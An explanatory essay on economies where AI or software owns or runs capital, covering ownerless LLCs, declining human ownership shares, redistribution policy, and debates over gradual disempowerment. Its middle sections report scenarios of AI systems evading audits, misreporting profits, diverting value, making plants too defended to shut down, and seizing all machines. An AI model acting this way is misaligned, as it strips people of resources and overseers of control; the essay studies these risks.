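In *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019), Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, explains how a program could control a limited liability company (LLC) that nobody owns. An LLC's owners are called its members, and a contract called an operating agreement sets out how to run it. A founder first sets up an LLC as its only member. The founder then has the company adopt an operating agreement that commits it to do whatever a certain program decides, transfers the program and its equipment to the company, and resigns. The company still owns property and can sign contracts, but it no longer has any members. The program needn't be clever. Bayern suggests that it could resell cloud computing, with a lawyer on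 retainer to answer lawsuits.

Matthew Scherer, another legal scholar, objected that courts would not let a company continue once its only member had left. Bayern replied with a version that always has members. The founder sets up two LLCs, makes each a member of the other, and leaves both. The companies then own each other, and no person owns either. Delaware doesn't let a corporation vote shares it owns in a corporation that controls it, but Bayern says the typical LLC statute contains no such rule. The two companies wouldn't need to vote anyway, because their operating agreements require them to follow the software.

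A founder could also keep one person as the company's only member but give them almost no power. Bayern pointed out in Oxford Law Blogs (2019) that everyone accepts single-member LLCs, so one cooperative human is enough to authorise the software, and a contract could forbid that person to change the arrangement. If the contract also denied them the profits, the company would in practice be a non-human owner, even though its records named a human member.

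Bayern and Scherer were both predicting how courts would read the statutes. Bayern thinks only one state's courts would need to agree with him, because other states normally leave a company's internal affairs to the state that chartered it. He maintained his position in *In the Company of Robots* (2021). He accepts that legislatures could repeal the relevant statutes and that a state could sue to dissolve such a company. Idaho and Utah have passed laws against recognising AI as a legal person. These laws don't obviously block Bayern's technique, since the legal person is the company and the software only makes its decisions.

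The machines could also be held in trust. An ordinary trust holds property for particular people, who can sue if the trustee misuses it. A purpose trust holds property for an aim, such as maintaining a telescope, and no person has a claim on the income. English law has traditionally refused to recognize most non-charitable purpose trusts because nobody could enforce them. Some offshore jurisdictions allow them, usually on condition that somebody acts as enforcer. A purpose trust can therefore do without a human beneficiary much more easily than without human supervision.

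In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), Lynn LoPucki, then a law professor at UCLA, regards Bayern's technique as workable and dangerous. He uses "algorithmic entity" to mean a legal entity with no human controllers, though it could still have human shareholders who collect the profits. He argues that software can lawfully run most kinds of company in most countries. A government that tried to forbid this would have little success, because companies can quickly move to another jurisdiction and governments compete to charter them. American states also don't know who controls the companies they charter, so they couldn't tell which ones had no human in charge. A 2021 federal law would have required most small companies to report who owns or controls them, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States.

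LoPucki expects algorithmic entities to do best in crime, since the police can't imprison a program. The same reasoning suggests these entities would have less of an advantage in heavy industry. A program can move to another country in seconds and a company can re-register there in days, but a steelworks can't move. The local government can tax, inspect or seize it without knowing who owns it.

Wealth might also lose its owner by mistake. In *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026), the law professor Frank Fagan gives the example of an automated newsletter that gathers articles, emails them to subscribers and collects the payments. If the record of who owned it disappeared, it would carry on as before. The economist Tyler Cowen, whom Fagan discusses, has suggested that when AI agents create further agents without instructions, nobody owns the new ones. Fagan is mainly concerned about tax.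 An automated tax-filing service with no identifiable owner could escape taxation and undercut competitors that pay tax, so people would have a reason to make their software ownerless on purpose.

His remedy is to apply old property rules. If someone can trace a program to its creator or to a private server, it belongs to the creator or the server's owner. If nobody can, it belongs to whoever first breaks its encryption and takes control. The government could offer a bounty when the program isn't worth the effort. This approach could work for a newsletter, but it would be much harder to apply to a program that was better at computer security than the people trying to capture it.

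### Why a small share may not stay small

The law therefore offers several ways to create a non-human owner, but somebody has to give it wealth or let it keep what it earns. Alexander imagined a philanthropist who endows an automated charity to support mathematics. He thought that a charity with 0.1% of the money would have about 0.1% of the influence, and that human preferences would still guide almost everything else. This is true on the day of the gift, but afterwards the charity's influence depends on how much each owner spends.

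Sahil Sharma's *Growth Without Us* (August 2026) states that when an economy is growing as fast as it technically can, the human ownership share falls at the rate at which people consume their wealth.

The derivation takes one step beyond von Neumann's result that the interest rate equals the growth rate at maximum growth. If an owner reinvests everything, their wealth grows at the interest rate, so it keeps pace with the economy. People who consume part of their wealth each year fall behind by the amount they consume:

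growth of human share = (interest rate − consumption rate) − growth rate = −consumption rate

The consumption rate is the fraction of their wealth that people consume in a year. If it is 2%, their share shrinks by about 2% a year, whether the economy grows by 5% or 50%.

But people's consumption also slows the whole economy. If people owned everything, the economy would grow exactly as fast as their wealth, and their share would stay at 100%. The share falls only if somebody else owns part of the wealth and consumes a smaller fraction of it. If non-human owners consume nothing, then at each moment:

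rate of decline of human share = consumption rate × (1 − human share)

With human ownership at 100%, the decline is zero. Sharma's rule is the limit in which people own very little and their consumption has little effect on growth.

Suppose two funds start with 100 each and earn the steel and robot companies' 25% return. People own one fund and consume half of its return every year, while a machine owns the other and reinvests everything.

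| Years | Human wealth | Machine wealth | Human share | Human consumption over the next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 50% | 12.5 |
| 10 | 325 | 931 | 26% | 41 |
| 20 | 1,055 | 8,674 | 11% | 132 |
| 30 | 3,424 | 80,779 | 4% | 428 |

After 30 years, the share of everything that people own has fallen to about 4%, but their wealth and consumption are both 34 times larger than at the start.

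If people had owned both funds and still consumed half of their return, the economy would have grown by 12.5% a year. After 30 years it would be worth 6,849, less than a twelfth of the economy in the table. But people would own all of it, so they would be twice as rich as they are when the machine fund is given away.

People could also keep up by spending less. If they consumed only 1% of their wealth each year, they would still own 44% after 30 years. Their consumption would start at 1 instead of 12.5, but would overtake that of the bigger spenders after 26 years. However, most people own too little to live on 1% of their wealth.

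The mathematics charity wouldn't stay small either if it saved all its income to fund theorems in the distant future. If it started with 0.1% of the economy, everyone earned a 25% annual return and people consumed half of theirs, the charity would own more than half of the economy after 66 years. At a 5% return, this would take nearly 290 years, which is long enough for a war, a lawsuit or a bad investment to interrupt its growth. Most charities also spend money on their purpose, which slows their growth as much as consumption would.

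*Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) adds a reason to expect owners of this kind to spread. Firms that pay profits to households would probably lose out to firms that are owned by other firms or, like non-profits, effectively owned by nobody. Dividends from one firm to another cancel out across the economy, so only payments to households reduce the amount available to invest.

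Countries face a version of the same problem when foreigners own their industry. In one set of results from *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), foreign owners end up with about 70% of the capital stock if they reinvest their profits in the country. If they take all their profits home, they end up owning none of it, but domestic output falls to 70–75% of what it would have been. The simulation assumes full employment and that all savings go into investment, so it doesn't show that real economies would change this much.

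### Richer but outbid

Being 34 times richer is good as long as the supply of goods people want can also grow, but the supply of land can't and the supply of energy might not.

Suppose a government auctions the use of 100 plots of land every year, and each fund bids the same percentage of its wealth, too small to affect its growth. In the first year, the funds get 50 plots each. After 30 years, total wealth is 421 times larger, so a plot costs 421 times as much. People have 34 times as much to spend, which gets them only 4 plots, or about 8% of the land they had before. If they need those plots for houses and farms, they could be hungry and cramped despite all their robots.

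The robots would help somewhat, for example by putting up taller buildings and growing more food on each plot. The machine fund might also buy less land than its wealth would suggest. But if it can always find a profitable use for another plot, people have to pay as much for land as the fund could earn from it, even if growing wheat there costs much less.

The result would be very different if people owned the plots and lived on the rent, which would rise as the machine economy grew. Murphy's argument is strongest in this case. Human ownership of land and ore might not stop robots from multiplying, but it would entitle people to payment whenever they did. However, someone who sold a farm for ten times its former price and spent the money would then have to bid for land like everyone else.

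### A human economy beside a machine economy

In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) describe an economy divided in this way. They define transformative AI as AI that lets machines do every economically valuable task better than people. At first, human-owned companies collect the income from it. Later, AI systems might manage that income, either because their owners hand over authority to stay competitive or because the systems seize it. The systems could act as legal persons, through human "puppets", or illegally.

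If the AI still respects human property, people and AI systems accumulate machines side by side in what Growiec and colleagues call a dual economy. They expect the AI-owned share of physical capital to approach 100% as human work becomes a negligible part of production. They present this as a scenario and don't work out how much each side would save, but Sharma's rule implies that the human share has to shrink if people consume a larger fraction of their wealth than the AI systems do.

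Growiec and colleagues point out that inequality among people might fall in a dual economy, because the fastest-growing fortunes would no longer belong to people and so would not be counted. If AI systems owned 96% of the world and people divided the rest fairly evenly, the usual measures would show low inequality. Measured inequality can fall in the same way when foreigners acquire a country's most valuable assets, and it makes no difference to residents whether the new owner is a foreigner or a machine.

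The arrangement might not last, because the two economies would compete for energy, land and minerals on the same planet. Growiec and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable AI might simply disregard human property rights and take all the machines, after which human incomes would be whatever it chose, possibly zero. A share certificate is only as good as the court that enforces it. (People might also keep their shares and lose control of the companies, which is a separate danger.)

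### Ways to keep a human share

The policies in the same survey all depend on AI not seizing everything. Growiec and colleagues argue that once AI software is abundant, physical capital such as robots and computing hardware will limit growth, and the share of income going to the owners of that capital will approach 100%. They conclude that the effective policies are those that spread ownership of the machines or the income from them. A tax on the use of AI models, often called a token tax, might help at first but would bring in a shrinking share of output.

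Growiec and colleagues compare two main ways of spreading the gains. Universal basic income pays everyone cash, here funded by a tax on capital. Universal basic capital gives everyone a holding of productive wealth, such as shares in AI companies. They say this second policy would stop reducing inequality if people could sell their holdings or accumulate other people's.

The two-fund example shows how much the form of payment can matter. Suppose a government takes 4% of the machine fund's wealth every year. It can pay this out as cash, which people spend, or as shares, which they have to keep. In both cases, people still consume half the return on their wealth.

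| Policy | Human share after 30 years | Human consumption over the next year |
|---|---|---|
| No tax | 4% | 428 |
| 4% tax, paid in cash | 10% | 1,646 |
| 4% tax, paid in shares | 35% | 2,018 |

With cash, the human share keeps falling toward zero, although people live well on the tax. With shares, it levels off at 32%, according to the formula:

long-run human share = tax rate ÷ consumption rate

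The consumption rate is 12.5% of wealth, so a tax of 12.5% or more would eventually return the whole economy to people. Paying in shares gives people less to spend at first, 12.5 in the first year instead of 16.5. A ban on selling the shares wouldn't by itself keep the human share at 50%, because people spend half of the return while the machine fund reinvests everything it has left after the tax.

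In *Controlling the capital after AGI* (2026), Phil Trammell and Anson Ho, researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, compare such policies by how much control they give people over the machines. They rank basic income near the bottom, because people would control the machines only by voting for governments that tax and regulate companies. A sovereign wealth fund, in which the state owns shares on behalf of its citizens, gives somewhat more control, because the state can vote as a shareholder and would still receive dividends if a company moved abroad. Universal basic capital goes further by giving the votes and dividends directly to citizens.

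At the top of the scale, each citizen would own particular machines and have a switch to turn them off. Trammell and Ho admit that this may sound cartoonish and would be very dangerous if done badly. They include it because workers' power now comes partly from their ability to strike, which they would lose if robots did all the work. A switch would let people withdraw their machines from production, as strikers now withdraw their labor.

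They also consider the opposite view, that people wouldn't need control at all. Rich countries already support large numbers of people who can't work, especially the elderly, and that support could continue indefinitely. Anyone who wanted more security could use their basic income to buy shares. Trammell and Ho reply that people might save too little, and that widespread ownership protects everyone from a few very powerful owners, so individuals have too little incentive to pay for it themselves. The comparison with pensions is also weaker than it looks, because pensioners can vote and the taxpayers who support them expect to grow old too, a reason for support that wouldn't apply to an AI fund.

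A government can take wealth from a non-human owner only if it can find that wealth. Growiec and colleagues expect owners to move capital abroad unless countries cooperate. They also cite Korinek and Lockwood's argument that a tax on human consumption may fail once AI systems use a large part of output for other purposes, because the tax wouldn't apply to that use. A fund that reinvests everything would pay no consumption tax.

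Taxes on land and energy are harder to escape, because land can't move and electricity meters already exist. But natural resources currently account for less than 5% of income, so these taxes wouldn't raise enough until resources became much scarcer relative to machines. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed that governments cap the production of robots and computing hardware, auction permits to build them, and pay the proceeds to citizens as a dividend. In Growiec and colleagues' economic framework, this is equivalent to a tax on capital that pays for a basic income, but it is harder to evade because the builder pays before the machine exists. An inspector would only have to check that a data centre had a permit, without having to work out who owned it.

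## How an economy built for people could stop serving them

An economy could stop serving people without anyone taking their property. This would happen if owners could no longer change what their companies did or get money out of them. A retired teacher whose pension fund owns part of a robot factory, for example, could keep her whole stake and still have no influence over what the factory makes.

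### Would anyone pay for a loop?

Alexander argued that his own stable loop could form only by accident. In the beginning there are people but no companies, so the first companies have to sell to people. Later companies can sell to those companies, and so on, but every chain of orders leads back to a person. Nobody would pay to set up two companies that served only each other, because nobody would want what they made. A very rich person could do it, but Alexander couldn't see why they would.

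This explains why nobody would set up a loop of industries that supply one another, but the present economy already contains many. Steelmakers use machinery made of steel, and power stations use equipment from factories that run on electricity. These loops serve people because some of their output goes to people. If people stopped buying robot butlers and steel garden furniture, the robot and steel companies would continue to supply each other and would grow faster. A machine-only economy could arise in this way, if existing loops stopped supplying people.

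Those branches would decline only if people stopped buying, and people with money rarely stop. A reader of the essay on Slate Star Codex pointed out that even if nearly everyone became economically useless, there would still be a few million people who were extremely rich because they had owned the first AI systems. The historical argument therefore depends on the owners keeping control of their companies.

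Alexander allowed one exception, in which a hundred layers of companies separate a mining company from the nearest human customer and each layer wants something slightly different from what the layer below it wants. The differences could add up until the mining company was doing something that had little to do with anyone's wishes. He gave no figures, but if each layer preserved 99% of the purpose of the one below, about 37% would be left after a hundred layers, and if each preserved 95%, about 0.6% would be left.

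That calculation assumes nobody corrects the errors. In practice, a carmaker that gets the wrong steel sends it back, and a carmaker whose cars nobody wants goes bankrupt and stops ordering steel. Errors survive when they suit the immediate customer. Alexander's example is a proposal to build floating platforms halfway between New York and London, so that traders could profit from the time light takes to cross the Atlantic. He wasn't sure which human need this would serve. But the traders would presumably spend their profits on themselves, so the platforms would still serve people, though wastefully, and wouldn't be part of an economic loop that excludes them.

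He also described a company that nobody could close. A programmer writes a ride-hailing app that takes payment in Bitcoin and pays anyone who lends it computing power. The government could arrest the programmer, but to stop the app it would have to arrest every driver and passenger. Such a company would be very hard to control, but it would still serve human passengers.

### The production web

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, told a more detailed story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). It begins with software that reads a company's accounts and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find it can manage their staff directly. Companies that don't use it fall behind, so it spreads through nearly every industry. Some companies replace their chief executives with it.

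The most automated companies make deals faster than anyone else, and they increasingly deal with one another. They supply materials, land, construction and power, and some have robots that can build almost anything. Critch calls this group a production web because it can operate without input from outside companies. One member develops software that can do engineering, including improving the management software. Within a few years, software and robots have replaced nearly all the workers, who retire on very generous terms.

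At this point few people have much to complain about, because the companies sell them plenty of goods at very low prices. Each company roughly tries to maximise production in its industry, but its true objective is encoded in a huge set of numbers, left over from its early training, that nobody can interpret. Because banks are too slow for them, the companies switch to digital currencies, which leaves regulators without the records they would need for an audit. Board members can no longer tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. The courts can't do much either, because competition law focuses on harm to consumers, and consumers are getting low prices.

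Eventually everyone realises that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival. By then people depend on the companies for basic needs, and the plants are too well defended to shut down. The companies no longer need to appease anyone, so less and less of what they do benefits people. In the end they use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

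Critch tells two other versions of the story that end the same way. In one, engineers lose their jobs before managers. In the other, banks automate themselves to keep up. Regulators demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies and boom, so stricter countries relax their rules or lose influence. Critch compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the rest keep going, and it hardly matters who is in front. He thinks competition to produce more would be equally robust, so fixing one company or AI system would not change where the economy was heading.

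The different versions show that the order of events doesn't matter much to the story. But Critch assumes the same competitive pressure in all of them, so they are not independent evidence for the story.

The early steps are easy to believe. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) also expects AI to replace human managers, because companies that refused would immediately be at a disadvantage, and it warns that people would lose the skills they needed to take charge again. Visa's imagined shopper, who stops checking purchases after a thousand approvals, gives up control in a similar way on a small scale, but can still cancel the card. It is much less clear how companies that act without asking their owners would come to ignore them.

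### Could loyal companies do this?

In the comments on Critch's post, Paul Christiano, an American researcher on AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), asked why a company loyal to its shareholders would aim to maximise production. A loyal company would also automate everything, trade with other automated companies and reinvest heavily, but it would do so to have more to give its shareholders, and it would hand over the money when they wanted it. He argued that we might be able to predict from competition how the machines would invest, but not what would happen to the proceeds. If food or oxygen ran short, a loyal company would put as much effort into securing them for its owners as it put into building factories.

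Critch replied that loyalty is a matter of degree. At first, the board meets regularly with its automated chief executive to correct the software's decisions. These meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the software to carry on without them, even if it warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely. Every board would like all the others to stop skipping these meetings, but they fail to agree, and competition law may forbid an agreement. Each system satisfies its own users well enough for them to keep it running, while the economy as a whole moves away from what any of them want. The boards are in much the same position as the companies in the layoff trap, which keep automating although they would all earn more if they stopped sooner.

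Critch also warned against treating an almost perfectly loyal system as perfectly loyal. Multiplying 0.9999 by itself a million times gives almost zero. But as with Alexander's hundred layers, small errors matter only if they compound and nobody corrects them.

Christiano disagreed that the software in this story was only slightly disloyal. He considers software a central example of misalignment if it keeps its owners happy day to day while using their property against their interests, and only constant checking would prevent this. Another commenter suggested that the disagreement might be about how hard the checking is. If a small team can correct a system in a couple of days, it was probably only slightly misaligned, but if correcting it takes a large fraction of the work that went into training it, something was badly wrong from the start.

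Christiano's argument is stronger in this exchange, because owners can stop supervising a company and still collect its profits. A board that no longer approves every purchase can leave a standing instruction to pay out a tenth of profits each year without slowing any deals. For Critch's story to hold, the company would have to evade that instruction, perhaps by misreporting its profits, which would make it disloyal in the ordinary sense.

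However, an AI chief executive that only maximised the share price could harm its shareholders. As another commenter pointed out, a company can increase its value by poisoning the place where its shareholders live, or by ruining a competitor whose shares they also own. To serve its shareholders, the AI would have to understand what they wanted as people, which is harder to measure than a price.

Critch also expected the whole to go wrong because he thought the parts of rival societies that specialise in production might learn to cooperate better than the societies themselves do. Christiano asked for an example and considered American and Chinese companies that make the same product. An American company that gave its methods to Chinese competitors would lose money, so competition would discourage that kind of cooperation. Critch suggested that two monopolies might agree to charge each other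 less. But a bargain that benefits both companies also benefits their shareholders, as long as the companies are loyal to them.

Governments might also intervene. A commenter noted that the United States, its NATO allies and Japan had a combined GDP of over $40 trillion, that China's was over $14 trillion, and that these countries regulate companies for reasons far less serious than human extinction. If their AI advisers were honest, leaders would hear about the danger in time, and there would be few enough leaders to make a deal. Critch was less optimistic. He gave at least a 10% chance that two or more cultures would keep loosening their control of technology this century until humanity died out, compared with at most about 3% for a world takeover by a single power. These were personal estimates that he did not derive from the story.

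### When companies and governments need people less

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose influence without any sudden takeover by AI. People control institutions explicitly by voting and choosing what to buy, but they also have influence because institutions can't function without them. An employer that treats workers badly has trouble hiring, a government that ruins its taxpayers loses revenue, and an army needs soldiers who will obey orders. If machines did the work and the fighting, and the companies that owned them paid the taxes, these constraints would disappear even if nobody intended it.

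Losing wages would also weaken people's influence as customers, since most of them get their spending money from work. A boycott can ruin a company that makes 80% of its sales to people, but if that share falls to 4%, the company can ignore a boycott and will design its products for whoever buys the other 96%.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people control a shrinking share of the economy but may live better than before, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer secure what they need to live. In the two-fund example, people ended up relatively disempowered but much richer. They could become absolutely disempowered too if the machine fund outbid them for farmland.

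Wages may hold up better than this argument implies. In the main example in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026), labour income near full automation is proportional to the share of tasks that still need people, multiplied by a measure of how productive their surroundings make them. If the share of tasks halves while the productivity measure doubles, labour income stays the same. Stable labour income would protect workers' living standards but not necessarily their influence, because their share of total income could still shrink, as it does in Restrepo's model.

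A government could tax the machines and use the money to support people. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this shifts the burden from one weakening institution to another, since a government that lives on revenue from AI has less reason to listen to its citizens. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares such a government to a rentier state, which gets most of its income from a source such as oil rather than from its citizens' work. The paper therefore recommends that governments start taxing AI before they lose the incentive to look after people.

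The same paper claims that most people in rentier states such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have spent oil money on public jobs, subsidies and health care. The comparison is more useful once corrected, because many citizens there live comfortably but have little say in government, which is close to what relative disempowerment would look like. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so the outcome also depends on a country's institutions.

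### Who would still be in charge?

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *The Industrial Explosion*, accepts that most people could lose their influence but doubts that everyone would. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he argues that if people own the machines, the income that used to go to workers will go to those owners. Even if AI systems earned wages, competition among systems that are easy to copy might push those wages down to the cost of running them. If it didn't, governments could tax away more than half. He expects extreme inequality, with power in the hands of a few owners, executives and officials. He can't see how those few would also lose control unless their AI systems were disloyal, because honest advisers would warn them and so small a group could reach an agreement.

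If Davidson is right, *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a serious danger to most people but not an economy without human goals. An economy run for a few dozen owners could be terrible for everyone else, but the owners could still decide what it made.

Jan Kulveit replied that someone can own an income in name but have very little say over it. For example, the British tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, descends from officials who collected customs duties in the thirteenth century. The king had a lot of say over how that money was spent then, but he has almost none now. Kulveit added that property rights depend on a state to enforce them, and that investors might find it hard to own a bit of everything while technology was transforming the economy.

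Another commenter objected that English kings knew they were losing power. Charles I defied Parliament and was executed, and James II was deposed. Later kings yielded more peacefully, partly because they knew what had happened to the others. The history therefore looks more like a violent takeover followed by some prudent surrenders than a gradual loss of control. It still supports Kulveit's narrower point that a title is worth little without the power to enforce it.

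They also disagreed about whom a government's AI would obey. Kulveit thought that if it obeyed the president personally, the country would become a dictatorship, which citizens and the rest of the government would resist. If it served the state as an institution, officials might come to approve whatever it decided. Davidson asked why those officials wouldn't foresee this and change the AI's goals. Kulveit's answer depends on his view that people at the top of large institutions often serve the institution more than they control it. That view is plausible for a prime minister with a large civil service, but less so for a founder who controls most of a company's votes.

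Davidson then tried to build his own stronger version of the argument. In his scenario, around 20 AI companies and several blocs of countries compete using AI that doesn't seek power but isn't fully loyal either. Anyone who uses it gains an advantage over other people, even though it diverts more than 99% of the value it creates to whatever it prefers. People persuade themselves that its projects are worthwhile or that AI deserves to inherit the world. Truthful AI sells badly because customers don't like what it tells them.

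In that version, people have a reason to pay for activity that serves nobody, because each wants to get ahead of the others. Alexander had argued from history that such a reason was missing. Davidson found the story coherent but doubted that people would change their beliefs so much, or that AI would stay only partly loyal while millions of AI systems worked on improving alignment. He guessed that if researchers solved alignment, everyone being disempowered would be about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

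People might also vote to stop the process. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a kind of corporation that would let AI systems accumulate resources, and acknowledges that they might come to control much of the economy. The proposal relies on people keeping the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. But this doesn't answer Kulveit and colleagues, who doubt that voting would remain effective once governments no longer needed voters for anything else.

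People would probably fight the decline, which is a better reason to doubt that it would be smooth. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the feedback in *Gradual Disempowerment* always makes things worse. People who expect to lose their livelihoods organise before it happens, much as depositors who fear that a bank will fail can cause it to fail by withdrawing their money. Jedlička thinks the expectation of advanced AI could therefore produce a major social upheaval before the technology arrives. He doesn't say who would win. Strikes and tax revolts work best while companies and governments still depend on people, so resistance would have a much better chance early than late.

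### Does capital already serve itself?

Alexander, Critch and Kulveit all worry that an economy that now broadly serves people might stop doing so. Nick Land, by contrast, thinks people were never really in charge. In *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* (2017), he presents capitalism as a runaway process in which commerce and industry drive each other. Profits pay for machines, which earn profits that pay for more machines. Land believes that capital's only purpose is to grow and that people are its temporary host.

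Part of this is the descriptive claim that capital expands because it produces more capital, and that what people want affects its direction only as long as it depends on them as workers and customers. The main objection is that most output still goes to people, as it did in the German accounts for 2004. Kalecki's work raises another difficulty because it suggests that expansion depends on new inventions or business confidence, which a runaway process should not need.

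Land could reply to the first objection that capital has to feed and reward people while it depends on them, just as von Neumann counted workers' food among the inputs. But then his theory fits both high and low consumption, and we can't yet tell from the record whether he is right or Marshall is, who held that consumers ultimately regulate production. Their predictions differ only when machines can replace workers. Land should then expect consumption to dwindle even if nobody chooses that, whereas Marshall would expect the owners to keep spending their profits.

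The book *Exocapitalism* offers a newer version of the idea. According to an essay in e-flux, an art and theory journal, capital is becoming indifferent to keeping people alive, and it favours software because physical products need workers, have fixed costs and are hard to scale up. This describes some software companies quite well, but a self-reproducing economy would consist largely of mines, furnaces and power stations. Even AI companies now need enormous amounts of concrete and electrical equipment.

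Land also makes a metaphysical claim about desire. 421's *Nick Land* explains that he took from the French philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari the idea that desire is a productive force that connects things, not a feeling of lack. Land extended this idea to a cosmic, impersonal process of desire, with human minds and capitalism both just parts of it. On this view, capital could want to grow in the same literal sense that a person wants something.

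The main objection to the metaphysical claim is that it does not help us explain or predict what capital does. A forest fire also produces the heat it needs to spread, and we can predict its path without supposing that it wants to burn. If desire is in everything, it is also in whatever resists capital, so Land's metaphysics gives us no reason to expect capital to prevail.

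## What prices and GDP would measure

Marshall thought consumers ultimately regulated what an economy produced. If people bought nothing, machine-run companies would still charge one another prices, and statisticians could still add up the companies' output, but it is less clear what those prices and totals would measure.

### How consumers' prices reach goods they never see

Leonid Kantorovich, a Soviet economist, worked out in 1939 how to plan production when resources are scarce, and later won a Nobel Prize for it. *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy* (McAllester, 2026) restates this result for an economy in which people are only customers and do none of the production or management.

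The economy has natural resources and a list of processes, each of which uses up some goods and makes others. A plan sets the speed of every process, and it is feasible if it doesn't use more of any good than there is. People get whatever is left over. The aim is to maximise this total:

objective = sum over all goods of (price people pay × quantity they get)

McAllester calls a plan optimal if no small feasible change would raise the total value, at current prices, of what people get. Some goods, such as engines that go straight into cars, never reach people directly and so have no consumer price. The solution instead gives each of these goods a shadow price, which is the value that one more unit would add to what people get.

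Suppose people buy two things made of steel. A robot butler takes 2 tonnes and sells for 600, while a garden bench takes 1 tonne and sells for 200. A tonne of steel is worth 300 in a butler and 200 in a bench, so the economy should make more butlers and fewer benches. As butlers become more common and benches scarcer, the prices might settle at 500 and 250. A tonne of steel is then worth 250 in either use, which is its shadow price. If making a tonne of steel takes a tonne of ore and nothing else, a tonne of ore is also worth 250.

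Kantorovich showed that a plan is optimal exactly when there are shadow prices at which every process in use breaks even and no idle process would make a profit. The manager of a steel mill can therefore use the prices to judge a new furnace without knowing anything about butlers. If the furnace needs 1.2 tonnes of ore per tonne of steel, she can see that it would use 300 worth of ore to make 250 worth of steel. Separate firms seeking profit end up with the same plan as a central planner, which McAllester finds ironic in a result from a Soviet economist.

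The objective has weaknesses even when people do buy. Rich people's wishes count for more because they spend more. McAllester suggests that prices would better reflect what people value if everyone had the same basic income, but he leaves fairness out of his model. Goods not yet on sale have a price of zero by convention, so a plan can pass the test while leaving out something people would pay for. McAllester also leaves open whether an automated system that kept adjusting production could drift away from what people wanted as technology changed.

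### Prices when nobody buys

McAllester assumes there are customers. Without them, every consumer price is zero, so the objective is zero whatever the economy does. Every feasible plan is then optimal, including doubling the number of mines or switching everything off. Shadow prices of zero also pass Kantorovich's test, because a process with worthless inputs and outputs breaks even.

A market without people could still have prices. McAllester's model places no value on building up a bigger stock of machines for next year, whereas von Neumann's does. The steel and robot companies could settle on 8 tonnes of steel per robot without a consumer because that is the only price at which both earn the same rate of profit.

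That price is useful to them. The table compares their present way of making steel with two alternatives.

| What it takes to make a tonne of steel | Cost in steel, at 8 tonnes per robot | Fastest possible growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 robot (present method) | 0.80 tonnes | 25% |
| 0.08 robot and 0.2 tonnes of steel | 0.84 tonnes | 22% |
| 0.05 robot and 0.3 tonnes of steel | 0.70 tonnes | 34% |

A manager who picks the cheapest method also picks the one that lets the economy grow fastest, even if she never thinks about the growth rate. The encyclopedia article *Optimal Growth* describes the general result that von Neumann's fastest balanced growth comes with prices that make the methods in use the most profitable.

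So prices can guide expansion without reflecting anyone's tastes. A robot's price in steel would rise if robots became harder to make, but it wouldn't change if everyone who had ever liked robots died. If a machine bought lamps to meet a target of its own, however, anyone willing to count it as a consumer could include its lamps in Kantorovich's objective. The steel mills would then produce for that target just as they had produced for people who wanted butlers.

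"The market maximises growth" is a result about von Neumann's model, and it does not show that a market without people wants growth. The American economist Paul Samuelson warned against this kind of reasoning in his Nobel lecture, *Maximum Principles in Analytical Economics* (1970). He pointed out that a falling apple follows the path that minimises a certain mathematical quantity. Physicists find that description useful, but none of them thinks the apple is trying to minimise anything.

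It may not even describe a real market well. The apple always takes the minimising path, but the steel and robot companies reach the maximum growth rate only if they reinvest everything and keep the right proportions. Samuelson's own example of an economic system that maximises nothing is a model in which sales and investment drive each other, and he credits Harrod's work with pointing the way to it. If companies invest as Kalecki thought they do, an economy without people would be more like that model than like the apple.

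### Why growth doesn't show whom an economy serves

Even if an economy grew as fast as it could and nobody consumed anything, people might still be in charge of it and planning to consume later. Samuelson, Robert Dorfman and Robert Solow studied this kind of plan in a 1958 book, and their conclusion became known as the turnpike theorem, after the American word for a toll highway.

Samuelson explained the name with a drive from Boston to Los Angeles. The quickest way is to get onto a major highway early, stay on it for most of the trip and leave it near the end. Similarly, a planner who wants particular goods in 20 years should move quickly to the proportions that allow the fastest balanced growth, and switch to the goods she wants only toward the end. The longer the plan, the larger the share of it she spends close to the fastest growth path. Samuelson recalled a fruitless search for a proof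 in the 1950s, but others proved various versions, including McKenzie (1963) in *Turnpike Theorems for a Generalized Leontief Model*.

The goal matters little along the way in the example of the steel and robot companies, which again start with 80 robots and 400 tonnes of steel. One possible goal is to have as many robots as possible after 30 years, for people to use as butlers. Another is to have as much steel as possible by then, because a program with no human owner has a target for steel. The best plan for butlers ends with about 105,000 robots and no steel, while the best plan for steel ends with about 840,000 tonnes and no robots.

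| End of year | Tonnes of steel per robot, plan for butlers | Tonnes of steel per robot, plan for steel |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 20 | 4.9 | 5.1 |
| 25 | 5.8 | 3.9 |
| 28 | 2.4 | 13.3 |
| 29 | 13.3 | 0 |

The two economies are almost identical for the first 20 years and look very different in the last few, but their growth rates are the same throughout. At a price of 8 tonnes of steel per robot, the total value of the stock rises by 25% every year under both plans, because both recipes always earn 25%.

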